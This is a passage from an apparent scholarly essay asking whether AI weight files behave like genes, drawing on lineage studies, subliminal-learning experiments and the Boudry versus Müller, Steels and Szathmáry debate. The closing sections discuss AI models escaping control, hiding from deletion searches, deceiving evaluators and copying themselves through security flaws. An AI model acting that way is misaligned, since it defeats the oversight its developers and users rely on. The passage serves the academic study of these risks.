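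The totals are also poor predictors of later totals. Since both files had an average growth factor of 1, the analyst would predict 200 deployments of each after the second quarter, but there are 250. Neither file has changed, but each is now mostly in the market where it does well, so its average has risen to 1.25. Lewontin's point about prediction applies here too, because we can't work out a file's next average without knowing which combinations of file and market exist.

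The size of the markets also matters. If coding had started with 300 deployments and chat with 100, again split evenly between the files, A would have averaged 1.25 and B 0.75. The analyst would have called A the fitter file and flattery a handicap, although customers' preferences in each market were unchanged.

The conflict is less lasting than in the sickle-cell case because deployments mostly stay in their market. Human reproduction reshuffles the alleles in every generation, so children with two sickle alleles keep being born. If the same growth factors continued for a third quarter, A would have 96 percent of coding and B 96 percent of chat, and selection could change little after that. The totals would be most misleading while the markets were still mixed, or whenever a company moved a file from one market into the other.

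Sterelny and Kitcher's reply applies directly here. We can treat the market as part of the file's environment and replace the two averages with four figures, which are 1.5 for A in coding, 0.5 for A in chat, and the reverse for B. These figures include the information the averages left out, and each still belongs to a weight file. The weights are also causes by Woodward's standard, because if a company replaced B with A in a coding product and changed nothing else, the product's prospects would improve.

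The drawback is that a file no longer has a fitness of its own. For Turtel, the replicator would be the pattern of weights behind flattery. Here that pattern makes people more likely to copy a model in chat and less likely in coding, so whether it spreads overall depends on the proportions of the two markets, which are not in the weights.

The analyst must also learn that the market matters, and weight files contain no information about that. The evidence comes from comparing who bought each deployment, what they used it for and why they switched. Price, speed, language and the standing instructions in front of the user's text could each divide the market figures further. Each division makes the record more accurate, and we find it by studying deployments and their customers. Lloyd's question about the mice therefore applies to AI: how would someone who tracked only weight files know where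 to divide the figures?

If the reply lets us treat everything around the weights as their environment, we can do the same for any other part of a deployment. For example, computers copy the text of a company's standing instructions exactly, and we could list the instructions' growth factors with different weight files as part of their environment. That record would be just as complete, so the method gives no reason to think that weights have a special place in the explanation.

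A population-level account can make the same mistake. All the identical copies of file A make up one checkpoint, so an analyst who counted each checkpoint's descendants and ignored the markets would also be averaging over unlike circumstances. This can happen with any unit. A population-level account avoids it only if it follows deployments and records where they are.

The two-market example is also a weaker objection than the sickle-cell one. A market is outside the deployment, as a wood is outside the moth, and moths still count as interactors even though dark ones do well in some woods and badly in others. A closer parallel would be a case where the growth factors depend on software inside the deployment. File A might succeed with a program that lets it run and test code but fail with a plain chat window, while file B does the opposite. Customers would then accept or reject the weights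 and software together, just as a child lives or dies with both alleles. The deployment would be the interactor for the same reason that Sober and Lewontin gave for looking at pairs of alleles, and a fitness assigned to the file alone would be an average over the software it runs with.

### Which copies to count

The number of copies of a weight file depends heavily on how engineers set up their computers. This makes it a poor measure of the weights' success, though it is the obvious one if weights are replicators. Counting deployments, as in the table, avoids this problem, which is much worse for AI than for genes.

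The number of copies of a model is a poor measure of its popularity. Suppose a company keeps a copy on each of 500 servers, and an engineer then moves the model to one shared store, from which the servers load it when they need it. The number of stored files falls from 500 to 1, and customers notice no difference. If the company then keeps three backups in different cities, the number rises from 1 to 4, and again nobody's opinion of the model changes. Counting the copies in working memory is no better, because one running copy can answer many users at once. A faster chip could halve the number of running copies that a company needs while the model's popularity doubles.

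Genetics has a version of this problem, which biologists solve by considering only the gene copies that reach the next generation. An elephant has vastly more cells than a mouse, and nearly every cell contains a copy of the animal's genes, but this doesn't make elephant genes fitter, because the copies in an elephant's liver die with the elephant. Biologists usually measure how many copies are passed on by counting offspring, so even a gene-level record relies on knowing which things are organisms and which of them are parents.

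Dawkins's term for the copies that matter, germ-line replicators, is less helpful for weights. An elephant's liver cell will never give rise to another elephant, but a technician could use any backup of a weight file to start a new deployment or a new line of fine-tuned models. Nothing about a copy marks it as an ancestor until somebody builds on it.

We therefore have to choose what a weight file's fitness should measure, and different measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model handles a billion queries a day for a year, then its owner retires it and trains a replacement from scratch. Another model has few users, but forty teams fine-tune it, and other developers build on several of the fine-tuned versions. The first model is far fitter if fitness measures use, but the second is fitter if it measures descendants, because the first has none.

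Use is the right measure of how many people a model's habits affect now, but it doesn't measure reproduction and can't be used to predict which habits will be common among later models. The number of new deployments is a better measure of how existing files spread, because each deployment usually involves choosing one file over another. For long-term evolution, the best measure is the number of descendant checkpoints, which are the nearest thing to offspring.

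Counting descendants is also difficult. A hobbyist can publish 200 slightly different versions of a model in a weekend, and if nobody uses or builds on them, they should hardly count as 200 successes. One remedy is to count over two or three generations, so that a model with three children that many others build on ranks above a model with 200 that nobody uses. Merged models need another rule, since each parent contributes only part of the result. A model trained on another's outputs is even harder to classify, because it inherits some of the other model's behavior but none of its weights. A measure of the fitness of weights would have to exclude it, while a measure of the fitness of models would probably include it.

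Each of these measures for a weight file comes from what developers and customers did with deployments and checkpoints. A defender of the weight-centered view can use such figures, as geneticists use counts of offspring, but the central number in the account will then depend on units other than weights.

The exception is a model that has escaped human control, as in Turtel's predictions. Nobody would keep a master file for it, and defenders would try to delete every copy they found. A copy on a separate machine could be the only one to survive, so the number of separately stored copies would directly affect the model's chances of survival. Ten copies on one disk would still be little safer than one, because wiping the disk would destroy them all.

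## Whether AI traits are inherited through copied weights

How traits pass from one model to the next is a factual question, whereas how to count weight files is partly a matter of choice. If habits like flattery passed only through copied weights, anyone studying their spread would have to track the weights, which would strongly support the weight-centered view. If they also passed between models that share no copied weights, heredity among AI systems would extend beyond the replication of weights, and a record of copied files would miss part of it. Researchers have published a good deal of relevant evidence since 2025, mostly to trace stolen models or hidden faults.

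### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) has the largest body of data, drawn from the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. People who upload a fine-tuned model can add a tag naming the model it came from, and these tags link the models into family trees. One tree starts with Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and has 147 members in five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen children, only two of which have children of their own.

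Laufer and colleagues then compared the models' metadata, the short records that list each model's license, languages, task and other features. They scored how much the terms in two records overlapped, giving more weight to rare terms. Models from the same family were considerably more similar than models picked at random, and the similarity decreased as relatives became more distant.

Siblings, however, were more alike than parent and child, whereas random mutation would make them less alike. Suppose a parent has 100 features and ten of them change at random in each child. Each child differs from the parent in ten features, but two siblings differ in nearly twenty, because their changes rarely overlap. If both children have the same ten changes, the siblings are identical but still differ from the parent in ten features. The Hugging Face models are closer to the second case, so their changes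 must tend to go in the same direction.

In the records, the license changed in about 15 percent of 320,065 steps from parent to child, usually toward fewer restrictions. Models under Google's Gemma license often have children under the looser Apache or MIT licenses, even though the Gemma license requires anyone who distributes a derived model to include its terms. The listed task changed in 23 percent of steps. Children's records also tended to list fewer languages, with a strong drift toward English alone, and their documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

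Most of these traits are not in the weights. A license is text on a web page, and a developer can replace it without changing the weights. A child model has its parent's license because somebody kept it. Two siblings may have the same documentation because the same software wrote both, and Bourrat attributes this kind of resemblance to a shared location. Task and language are closer to behavior, but the records contain only what developers listed, not measurements. The trees also leave out every relationship that uploaders didn't report.

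The study therefore doesn't show whether weights carry behavior from parent to child. It does show that a trait, such as a license, can follow a line of copied weights without being encoded in them. To find out what the weights pass on, researchers have to examine the models' internals or test their behavior.

### What weights and outputs keep of their ancestry

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, looked for signs of ancestry in the weights alone. Many networks are a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the result so far. To compare two such models, Thakur and Khoury multiplied each block's input and output weights together, removed a pattern that all trained networks of this kind share, and compared what was left between the two models. Related models score close to 1, and unrelated ones close to 0.

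In a test on small language models of about 30 million parameters, the score ranked all 21 true descendants above all 24 unrelated pairs. The descendants had been made by further training, by deleting some weights or by rounding them. Three of the unrelated models were distilled from the reference model, meaning that they started from fresh weights and learned to imitate its outputs. Someone who looked only at the weights would conclude that these three had no connection with the reference model.

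A model's behavior might show that it inherited traits from another model even when no weights were copied. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small "student" models on the answers of three larger "teacher" models and kept the 19 students that improved. The students had 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and the teachers 8 to 120 billion, so no student could be a copy of its teacher's weights. For each of four candidate teachers, the researchers measured the probability the student assigned to that teacher's answers and subtracted the probability an earlier version of the same student had assigned to them. The candidate with the largest gain was the true teacher every time. Without this subtraction, the measure usually picked the wrong candidate.

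Distillation can pass on even a mannerism. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use certain unusual typographic characters far more often than other models do, and Rawat and colleagues found that models distilled from them do the same. More general tools can also detect relationships between models. *LLM DNA* (2025) arranges 305 language models into a family tree by their behavior and identifies both documented and undocumented relationships. The fingerprint in *TokenPrint* (2026) also works on models that share no weights.

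These results show that ancestry can leave traces in behavior when it leaves none in the weights. A child can also start with all of its parent's weights and still lose one of its parent's skills. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, built 25 small family trees by fine-tuning models on one task after another, such as solving math problems and then translating. They recovered every link in every tree from the distances between the models' weights. They also tried to identify each model's parent using only the probabilities that the models assigned to text. Their main method was right 74 percent of the time with the examples the models had trained on, and 56 percent with new examples of the same tasks. Guessing would have been right at most 17 percent of the time.

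Ogawa and colleagues checked whether models still showed signs of the tasks their ancestors had learned. On the ancestors' own training examples, the descendants assigned higher probabilities than the original base model did in 22 of 24 comparisons. On new examples of the same tasks, they did so in only 11 of 24, about what chance would produce. The descendants had inherited familiarity with particular texts, but there was little sign that they had inherited the skill, which would explain the drop. Twenty-four comparisons is a small number, and probability is only a rough measure of skill, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model inherits all of its parent's abilities along with its weights.

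*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar fading in families of image classifiers over four generations of fine-tuning. On the study's similarity scale, most models scored between 0.83 and 0.88 against a parent, about 0.55 against a grandparent and about 0.42 against a great-grandparent, while unrelated models stayed below about 0.2. Part of this decline comes from the method, because the researchers trained their scoring system to rank direct parents above everything else.

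They also tested whether the method still works when someone tries to hide a model's origin by distilling it into a much smaller network with a different design. The method detected the connection 76 percent of the time when the small network was a fairly good imitation, with 65 percent accuracy, but only 36 percent of the time when it was a poor one, with 49 percent accuracy. Shang and colleagues wrote that distillation involves no inheritance of parameters, but that students can still inherit their teacher's behavioral traits. How much a student inherits seems to depend on how well it learns from its teacher.

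### Subliminal learning

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns a habit from examples of it. If the teacher's answers flatter people, the student learns to flatter too. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and Turtel cites, is harder to explain because the training text is unrelated to the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They remove any text that mentions the trait and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often answers "cat", although it was fine-tuned only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

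They also found that the effect largely depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. Their explanation is that when two networks start from the same weights, training one to match the other's outputs tends to move its weights in the same direction as the other's. Suppose a single weight affects both which numbers a model writes and how much it likes cats. The weight starts at 1.0 in both models, and fine-tuning the teacher to like cats raises it to 1.2. The teacher's lists of numbers now differ slightly from the ones the student would write. Training the student to match them pushes its weight up toward 1.2, so the student comes to like cats more. In a network with different starting weights, the weight that controls these numbers may have no effect on cats, in which case matching the lists would not change how much the student likes them.

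Real networks have billions of weights, but Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this argument. Under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher, whatever the output is about. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect depends mainly on the rare positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens, and hiding those positions during training mostly removes it.

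Several groups have since tested whether the teacher and student need to share a base model, with differing results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats chose cats 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent before training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used much more data, a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Llama student trained on these lists chose cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same lists chose cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers.

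Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the most systematic test, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small models, mainly from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose developers had released versions that differ in known ways. This let them vary the starting weights, training data and network design separately. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

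| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different network designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Gains are measured in percentage points of probability for the teacher's preferred animal. Transfer between models with different starting weights happened more often than chance would explain, so shared starting weights are not necessary, but it was usually rare and weak. One exception was a student that shared neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher and gained 61 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after such long training that the students had become worse at predicting ordinary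 text, which few developers would accept.

Tang and colleagues also tried distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. Shared weights gave no consistent advantage in this setup. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of them the student learned more from the teacher built on a different base model than from one built on its own. However, a teacher's preference for bears shows in the probability it gives to the word "bear", even when the text never mentions bears. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, the researchers removed the animal names. Almost none of the preference then passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, although some still passed between copies of the same model.

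Skills may depend on shared weights even more than preferences do. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that could count the letters in words with 97.6 percent accuracy answered thousands of unrelated questions. A student built on the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far less accurate than its teacher. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, did not improve, scoring 9.8 percent before training and 9.5 percent after.

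### What shared starting weights contribute

Nobody copies weights from teacher to student in these experiments, but the results still give some support to the weight-centered view. The number lists work because both models descend from the same weight file. The same lists that make one model favor cats have little effect on most unrelated models. To predict which models could pick up a hidden trait from which others, we would need to know which weights they descend from, and a description of their behavior might not tell us. A developer who trains a new model on filtered text also takes a greater risk if the text comes from a related model than if it comes from an unrelated one.

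The experiments also provide a way to recognize the same pattern in parent and child, which Turtel's argument lacked. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, instructing a teacher to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the values passing through its network. The student acquires the preference by learning a similar vector during fine-tuning. A researcher could look for that vector in both models.

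But the trait's origin is awkward for the weight-centered view. When researchers create the preference with an instruction, the teacher has the same weights as the student before training, and the two differ only in a sentence placed in front of the teacher's text. The preference starts in the teacher's instructions, passes through lists of numbers, and enters a model's weights only when the student learns it.

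The shared weights made this transfer possible, but they don't explain why the student came to love cats instead of dogs. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, the shared base belongs to the structure that recurs in both models, and the numbers pass on the difference. Explaining a rise in the liking for cats would require both facts, but the weight-centered view and some population-level accounts would not include both.

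Sometimes the frequency of each number is enough to pass on much of the difference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared about as often as it did at the start of the teacher's lists. In Pythia models, these random lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect. In OLMo models they produced only 5 to 36 percent, so the order of the numbers, or their fit with the prompt, must matter more there.

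Most traits that people care about don't need a hidden channel to spread. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* notes earlier work in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, and reports that traits generally transfer between models more easily through prose than through numbers. Flattery, for example, is visible in the text, so a student model can learn it from a teacher of any ancestry. Weight ancestry probably matters most for traits that filters have removed from the visible text.

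### Populations that learn from one another

These experiments cover at most a few steps of descent, whereas Gilestro studied what happens over many generations. The simulation in which his models gradually lost rare skills contains no weights. It represents what a model knows as a list of items, each with a probability of appearing in the model's output. A child's probabilities are the proportions in a sample of *n* items from its parent. This is the Wright-Fisher process, the standard description in genetics of how chance alone changes a small population.

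The model can be used to calculate how much variety this kind of inheritance loses. Let *H* be the chance that two items drawn at random from an AI model's output differ. After *t* generations, the expected value of *H* is its starting value multiplied by (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*, where *n* is the sample size. With samples of 200 items, about 61 percent of the original variety remains after 100 generations.

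Whether a child model inherits a habit like flattery from its parent's answers depends on how often the habit appears in them. If the parent flatters people in one answer out of ten, 1,000 training answers will include about 100 examples of flattery. If the parent does something odd in one answer out of 10,000, there is a 90 percent chance that those 1,000 answers include no examples of it. A copied weight file would preserve both habits. Inheritance through text is therefore less faithful than file copying, but for common behavior it can easily be faithful enough for selection.

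Adding real, human-made examples to each generation slows the loss. As long as these examples are a minority, the effect depends on their number, not their share of the training data. One real example per generation preserves two thirds of the variety in the real data, and ten preserve 95 percent, whether the child is also trained on hundreds of its parent's items or millions.

Trained networks followed this model only approximately. Networks that generate sequences assigned some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than the model predicts. A network that draws handwritten digits lost variety faster. It began with thirty kinds of digit, and after fifteen generations, each trained only on the previous one's drawings, it could produce just one. When a tenth of each generation's training data was real, all thirty survived.

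Gilestro also followed three lines of language models for six generations. Each child started with its parent's adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a fixed base model, and learned one new skill. It also trained on 150 examples of skills its line had learned earlier. Lines that never merged reached 80 percent accuracy across all six skills, and their accuracy on the first skill they learned rose from 85 to 88 percent.

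This looks like successful inheritance through copied weights, but the practice examples may partly explain the result. The descendants that Ogawa and colleagues studied had no such practice and showed little sign of their ancestors' skills on new examples. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different tasks and measures, and Gilestro did not run a version without practice. If it holds up, skills persist in a line of fine-tuned models partly because of the text that developers train each generation on.

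Averaging weights was even less reliable. When every line had to average its adapter with another line's in each generation, accuracy fell from 65 to 27 percent, even though the computer calculated each average without error. Lines that merged with their own ancestor from three generations back finished at 66 percent.

Averaging outputs dilutes rare traits, a problem that critics of Darwin noticed in 1867. If a child learns equally from four parents and only one has a rare skill, the skill makes up a quarter as much of the child's training text as it would if the child learned from that parent alone. A child with four parents is also four times as likely to have a skilled parent as a child with one parent chosen at random, but the two effects cancel. Gilestro proved that, for rare skills, learning equally from several parents brings no advantage.

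Gilestro's strongest evidence against treating the weights as the unit of inheritance comes from a different test, in which he averaged the weights of two image classifiers trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Averaging them directly gave a worse model. A network's internal units can be renumbered without changing what the network does, so he matched up the two classifiers' units before averaging, and the result was about as good as either original. Matching did not help two classifiers that had learned contradictory labels for the same images.

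In language models, too, Gilestro could partly predict how badly a merger would go from how often the parents disagreed on the same questions, but not from the distance between their weight changes. He concluded that models inherit "a convention, a way of answering a class of questions", more than a set of weights. This goes a little further than his results, because the tests measured compatibility between parents rather than inheritance. But the results do make it hard to identify a trait with a particular set of weights, since very different weights can produce the same convention.

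### When a student is a replicate of its teacher

A replicate, in Godfrey-Smith's sense, must owe its likeness to the original, but AI models can also be alike for reasons unrelated to descent. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes an internal arrangement of categories that many small language models share. Distillation from related teachers was a suspected cause, so the study tested two models trained from scratch, without a teacher. Both showed the arrangement more clearly than two Llama models that had learned from a teacher. Models can therefore share this feature without one being a replicate of another. Similar training on similar text may be enough to produce it.

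Distillation experiments can use controls to rule out this kind of coincidence. In the subliminal learning studies, students trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher acquired its preference, while those trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers did not. Because changing the teacher changed the student, the student is a replicate of its teacher with respect to liking cats, if we allow the causal route to run through text. It would remain one even if the two models had no weights in common. Rawat and colleagues similarly compare the student with an earlier version of itself, which separates what it learned from its teacher from what it would have assigned a high probability to anyway.

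The same student may not be a replicate in other respects. The Nemotron student that learned from an expert letter counter did not get better at counting, so it did not inherit that trait, although it might well have picked up the teacher's tone. It is more useful to ask which traits would have been different with a different teacher than to ask whether distillation in general is replication.

Often nobody can answer even that question for models trained on web pages. Suppose a fifth of a company's training text comes from ten older models that all flatter people. Leaving out any one model's text would hardly change the new model, because the other nine supply plenty of flattery. Leaving out all ten might make it noticeably blunter. No single older model is responsible for the new model's flattery, so the new model isn't a replicate of any of them, even though together they made it resemble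 them. Rawat and colleagues found that real teacher models are hard to trace for a related reason, because modern models have already learned from one another in ways that nobody has fully recorded.

Selection could still work through such a mixture. Suppose only five of the ten older models flatter people, but users prefer those five, so they write 70 percent of the model-made text online. A new model that learns from this text will encounter text from flattering models more often than if all ten had written equal amounts. If most developers train on the same web pages, flattery will tend to spread. A record of weight files would list no parents for these new models, because their weights weren't copied from older ones.

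## Whether AI traits evolve for the benefit of weights

The strongest claim in the weight-centered view is the benefit claim, which holds that AI traits exist because they help the weights get copied. Copied weights can carry a trait from one model to the next even if the trait does not exist for the weights' benefit. Godfrey-Smith rejects the corresponding claim about genes, and his objection would apply even if weights were perfect replicators and models inherited traits only through them.

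### Evolution without a beneficiary

Godfrey-Smith objects only to describing evolution itself as a contest between agents that pursue goals and persist while bodies come and go. He doesn't object to the idea that organisms are well adapted, or to working out which behavior would leave the most offspring. In his 2009 book he grouped selfish genes with demons that possess people and with Freud's inner characters, such as the id. He thought such stories had a psychological pull, and he borrowed the writer Richard Francis's term "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of seeing plots behind every result of evolution.

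He preferred to ask what would happen if a certain mutation appeared in a certain population. A biologist can answer by working out which individuals would have more offspring and what the offspring would inherit, without treating genes as "ultimate beneficiaries". We can go further than he explicitly did. If two biologists agree on what reproduced and why, and disagree only about for whose benefit it happened, no observation could settle their disagreement, and we doubt there is any fact left to find.

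Altruism looks like the hardest case for this position, because the usual explanation names a beneficiary: the gene that an animal shares with the relatives it helps. Godfrey-Smith answered with a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli in which helping persists without such a beneficiary. The organisms in the model reproduce asexually. Gene A makes its carrier release a chemical that helps its neighbors but lowers the carrier's own fitness. Gene B does the same by another route, and an organism with both genes dies. That leaves A-carriers, B-carriers and free riders with neither gene. Suppose A-carriers meet B-carriers, while free riders meet only each other.

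Suppose, for illustration, that every organism would have two offspring if nobody made the chemical, that making it reduces that number by one, and that receiving it adds three. The A- and B-carriers then have four offspring each and the free riders have two, so both genes spread. The help survives because A-carriers and B-carriers meet each other, even though no carrier of either gene ever helps another carrier of the same gene. Altruism can therefore evolve without a gene's carriers benefiting from the help that the gene produces. We could still call A and B "selfish beneficiaries", but Godfrey-Smith replied that this only repeats that both do well.

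Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a product uses two models with unrelated weights, one to write code and one to review it, and each uses extra computing time to make its work easy for the other to use. If customers prefer products with helpful pairs, and developers build on both models, helpfulness will spread even though neither set of weights has helped its own copies. To predict this, we would need to know how developers pair models and which pairs they keep.

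### What Dennett and Queller defend

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, reviewing Godfrey-Smith's book in *Homunculi Rule* (2011), called the question "cui bono?" ("who benefits?") central to all evolutionary thinking. He agreed that talk of genes with strategies is partly metaphor, but considered this an advantage. Biologists who study mobile pieces of DNA, and the genes that suppress them, understand the conflict better by imagining two opponents. Dennett thought that giving up the idea of a beneficiary meant choosing to theorize "with both hands tied behind one's back", unless there were cases where the idea had led researchers into fruitless work. He had expected Godfrey-Smith to provide such cases, but found none in the book.

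Godfrey-Smith conceded that he hadn't compared the good and bad results of this way of thinking, and that nobody can refute a rule of thumb on principle if it works. But he thought its defenders usually wanted it to be more than a rule of thumb.

Dennett regards a gene as information that, like a poem, can pass from one physical form to another. In his thought experiment, a couple have their genomes sequenced, a computer mixes the sequences as sex would, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and puts it into an egg. Dennett counts the child, Hal, as theirs, even though none of their own DNA molecules went into him. Godfrey-Smith agrees that Hal is their child but denies that this makes reproduction a transfer of information, since people can use a computer to do something that normally happens another way. He regards two copies of a gene as separate material things that resemble each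 other.

The weight-centered view depends on something like Dennett's position, because a benefit needs a recipient that lasts. A particular weight file gains nothing when a technician copies it, and somebody may delete the original the next day. Only the pattern shared by all the copies could gain. But if information can change its physical form, it need not be stored in weights. When a developer distills a flattering model into a network with fresh weights, whatever information produced the flattery survives, but the old weights do not. We could therefore accept Dennett's account of beneficiaries and still conclude that flattery benefits a habit or a body of training text rather than weights.

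*A gene's eye view of Darwinian populations* (Queller, 2011) gives a more practical defense of treating genes as agents. Queller, a biologist, asked whether selection would favor a gene that gives a full sibling one extra offspring but leaves a half sibling with three fewer. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, we multiply each effect by relatedness, which is one half for full siblings and one quarter for half siblings. The gain is 0.5 and the loss is 0.75, so selection would oppose the gene. A full genetic model would take much longer to build. Queller accepts that genes don't really have strategies and that selection does not require faithful replicators. He treats the gene as an agent because this quickly produces hypotheses, which he can then check with a model.

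Queller also argued that genes score well on Godfrey-Smith's own scales for Darwinian populations. The main obstacle was deciding where one gene stops and the next starts, so Queller treated the copies of each variable site in the DNA, often a single letter, as a separate population. In a species of *N* individuals with two sets of chromosomes, each site has 2*N* competing copies, which replicate accurately, vary and affect the body. He added that Godfrey-Smith already accepted selection on genes that spread at the organism's expense, although these have most of the supposed defects of other genes.

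Godfrey-Smith admitted that this last point was a problem, and could answer it only for some cases, such as mobile DNA that moves as a unit and so has clear edges. He had a better answer about single letters. Each member of such a population is an A, C, G or T, so once all four are present, nothing new can appear. Most of a letter's success also depends on the letters around it. Longer stretches of DNA can acquire new abilities, but it is again unclear where they begin and end.

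Weights present much the same choice. If we treat each position in a weight file as having its own population, the members are single numbers. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values instead of four, which allows gradual change, but one number among billions usually has little effect, and its success depends on all the others. In sexual species, versions of a gene also compete for the same site while the genes alongside them keep changing. Godfrey-Smith assumed that species without sex have no separate populations for each site, and most AI models have a single parent. If we choose the whole weight file instead, the unit has clear boundaries and new abilities can appear. But identical files are one checkpoint, so "this trait benefits the weights" means only that checkpoints with the trait have more descendants.

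### Domesticated AI

Who benefits matters in practice because Hendrycks argues that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use Godfrey-Smith's scales to argue that AI is far from the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution. Companies borrow features from one another, so lines of descent mix. Engineers make large changes instead of many small ones and can partly foresee the effects. Above all, intelligent people decide which variants to keep.

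Boudry and Friederich compare this with domestication, which they define by control of reproduction. Many dog breeds descend from animals that people chose for meekness, while killing the aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions held throughout, yet the resulting animals were the opposite of selfish. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts with this broad sense of "natural selection" and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

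The comparison with dogs is more convincing than the scales. A population of wolves and a population of sheepdogs could have equal heritability and equal variation and still evolve in opposite directions, because different things determine which animals breed. A low score for AI on the scales would therefore be weak evidence about whether selfish traits will spread. Boudry made the better point in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*: "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction." Neither depends on whether weights are replicators.

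Boudry and Friederich consider it gratuitous, though not strictly wrong, to say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders into copying them by producing irresistible ears. Breeders' tastes already explain the ears. They think looking for a selfish replicator is useful mainly when no intelligent agent is doing the selecting. They also warn against confusing selfishness in Dawkins's sense with selfish behavior. A gene that spreads by making dogs gentle is "selfish" in Dawkins's sense, but the dog is still gentle. Even if AI traits did exist for the good of weights, it wouldn't follow that the models would be dangerous.

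Domestication does not make AI safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while controlling every step of their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich also don't rule out a model that understands how people are judging it and hides its aims, but they argue that such a model must already have selfish aims to hide, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to be the source, deceptive models would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their developers noticing and selecting against it.

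### Whether breeders can keep control

In an April 2026 *PNAS* paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that breeding AI may itself lead to a loss of control. Their breeder and ecosystem scenarios resemble domesticated and feral AI, but they doubt that the comparison with livestock is reassuring. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute (the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), farmers selected for traits that did not affect their control over breeding. Breeding cows for milk, for example, does not make them better at escaping. Developers, by contrast, select AI for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape.

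Their second argument is that any imperfect method of control favors whatever evades it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose 10,000 ordinary copies of a self-copying program are loose on the internet, along with 100 copies of a variant that hides better. Each search deletes 99 percent of the ordinary copies and 90 percent of the variant. After one search, 100 ordinary copies and 10 of the variant are left. After a second, there is one of each. The variant's share has risen from 1 percent to 50 percent, and if the survivors multiply before the next search, the new population will be much harder to find. Müller and colleagues therefore want human control of AI reproduction to be centralized and complete.

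The argument requires that descendants inherit the ability to hide, but not necessarily through weights. The same thing would happen if the ability came from a script that each program copied along with its model.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry responded that more intelligence doesn't bring a wish to escape. Chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. He also answered the objection that many users and hobbyists, not one central breeder, now shape open models. Most crops and dog breeds came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders too, and such varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will evolve toward one selfish type. If criminals select models for attacking computers, the resulting harm comes from the criminals' purposes. He noted that in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, people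 still choose the tests that determine which agents have offspring.

In July 2026, *PNAS* published a short version of Boudry's case alongside *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They argued that breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behavior, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. A rough calculation supports this. If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99 percent chance of missing it, but a deployment that handles ten million tasks a day will do it about ten times daily. They also argued that deception gives a system leverage over people, whether it came from selection or from training. A system might use that leverage to gain the ability to make varied copies of itself, and uncontrolled evolution could then begin. They cited experiments in which AI systems had replicated themselves without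 explicit instructions and had copied themselves to other machines by exploiting security flaws.

Boudry replied that dog breeders also judged only outward traits, for thousands of years, without understanding genetics. That is true, but a dog cannot work out what the breeder is looking for. His chess example has a similar weakness, because skill at chess does not help with copying files or obtaining a password, whereas a coding agent needs many of the skills that an escape would take. Boudry is right that having an ability does not imply a motive to use it. But a breeder's control depends on what the animals can do as well as what they want, and on this point Müller and colleagues have the stronger case. Their argument requires only one lapse in control to start the process they fear, and they acknowledge that the self-copying seen so far did not result from evolution.

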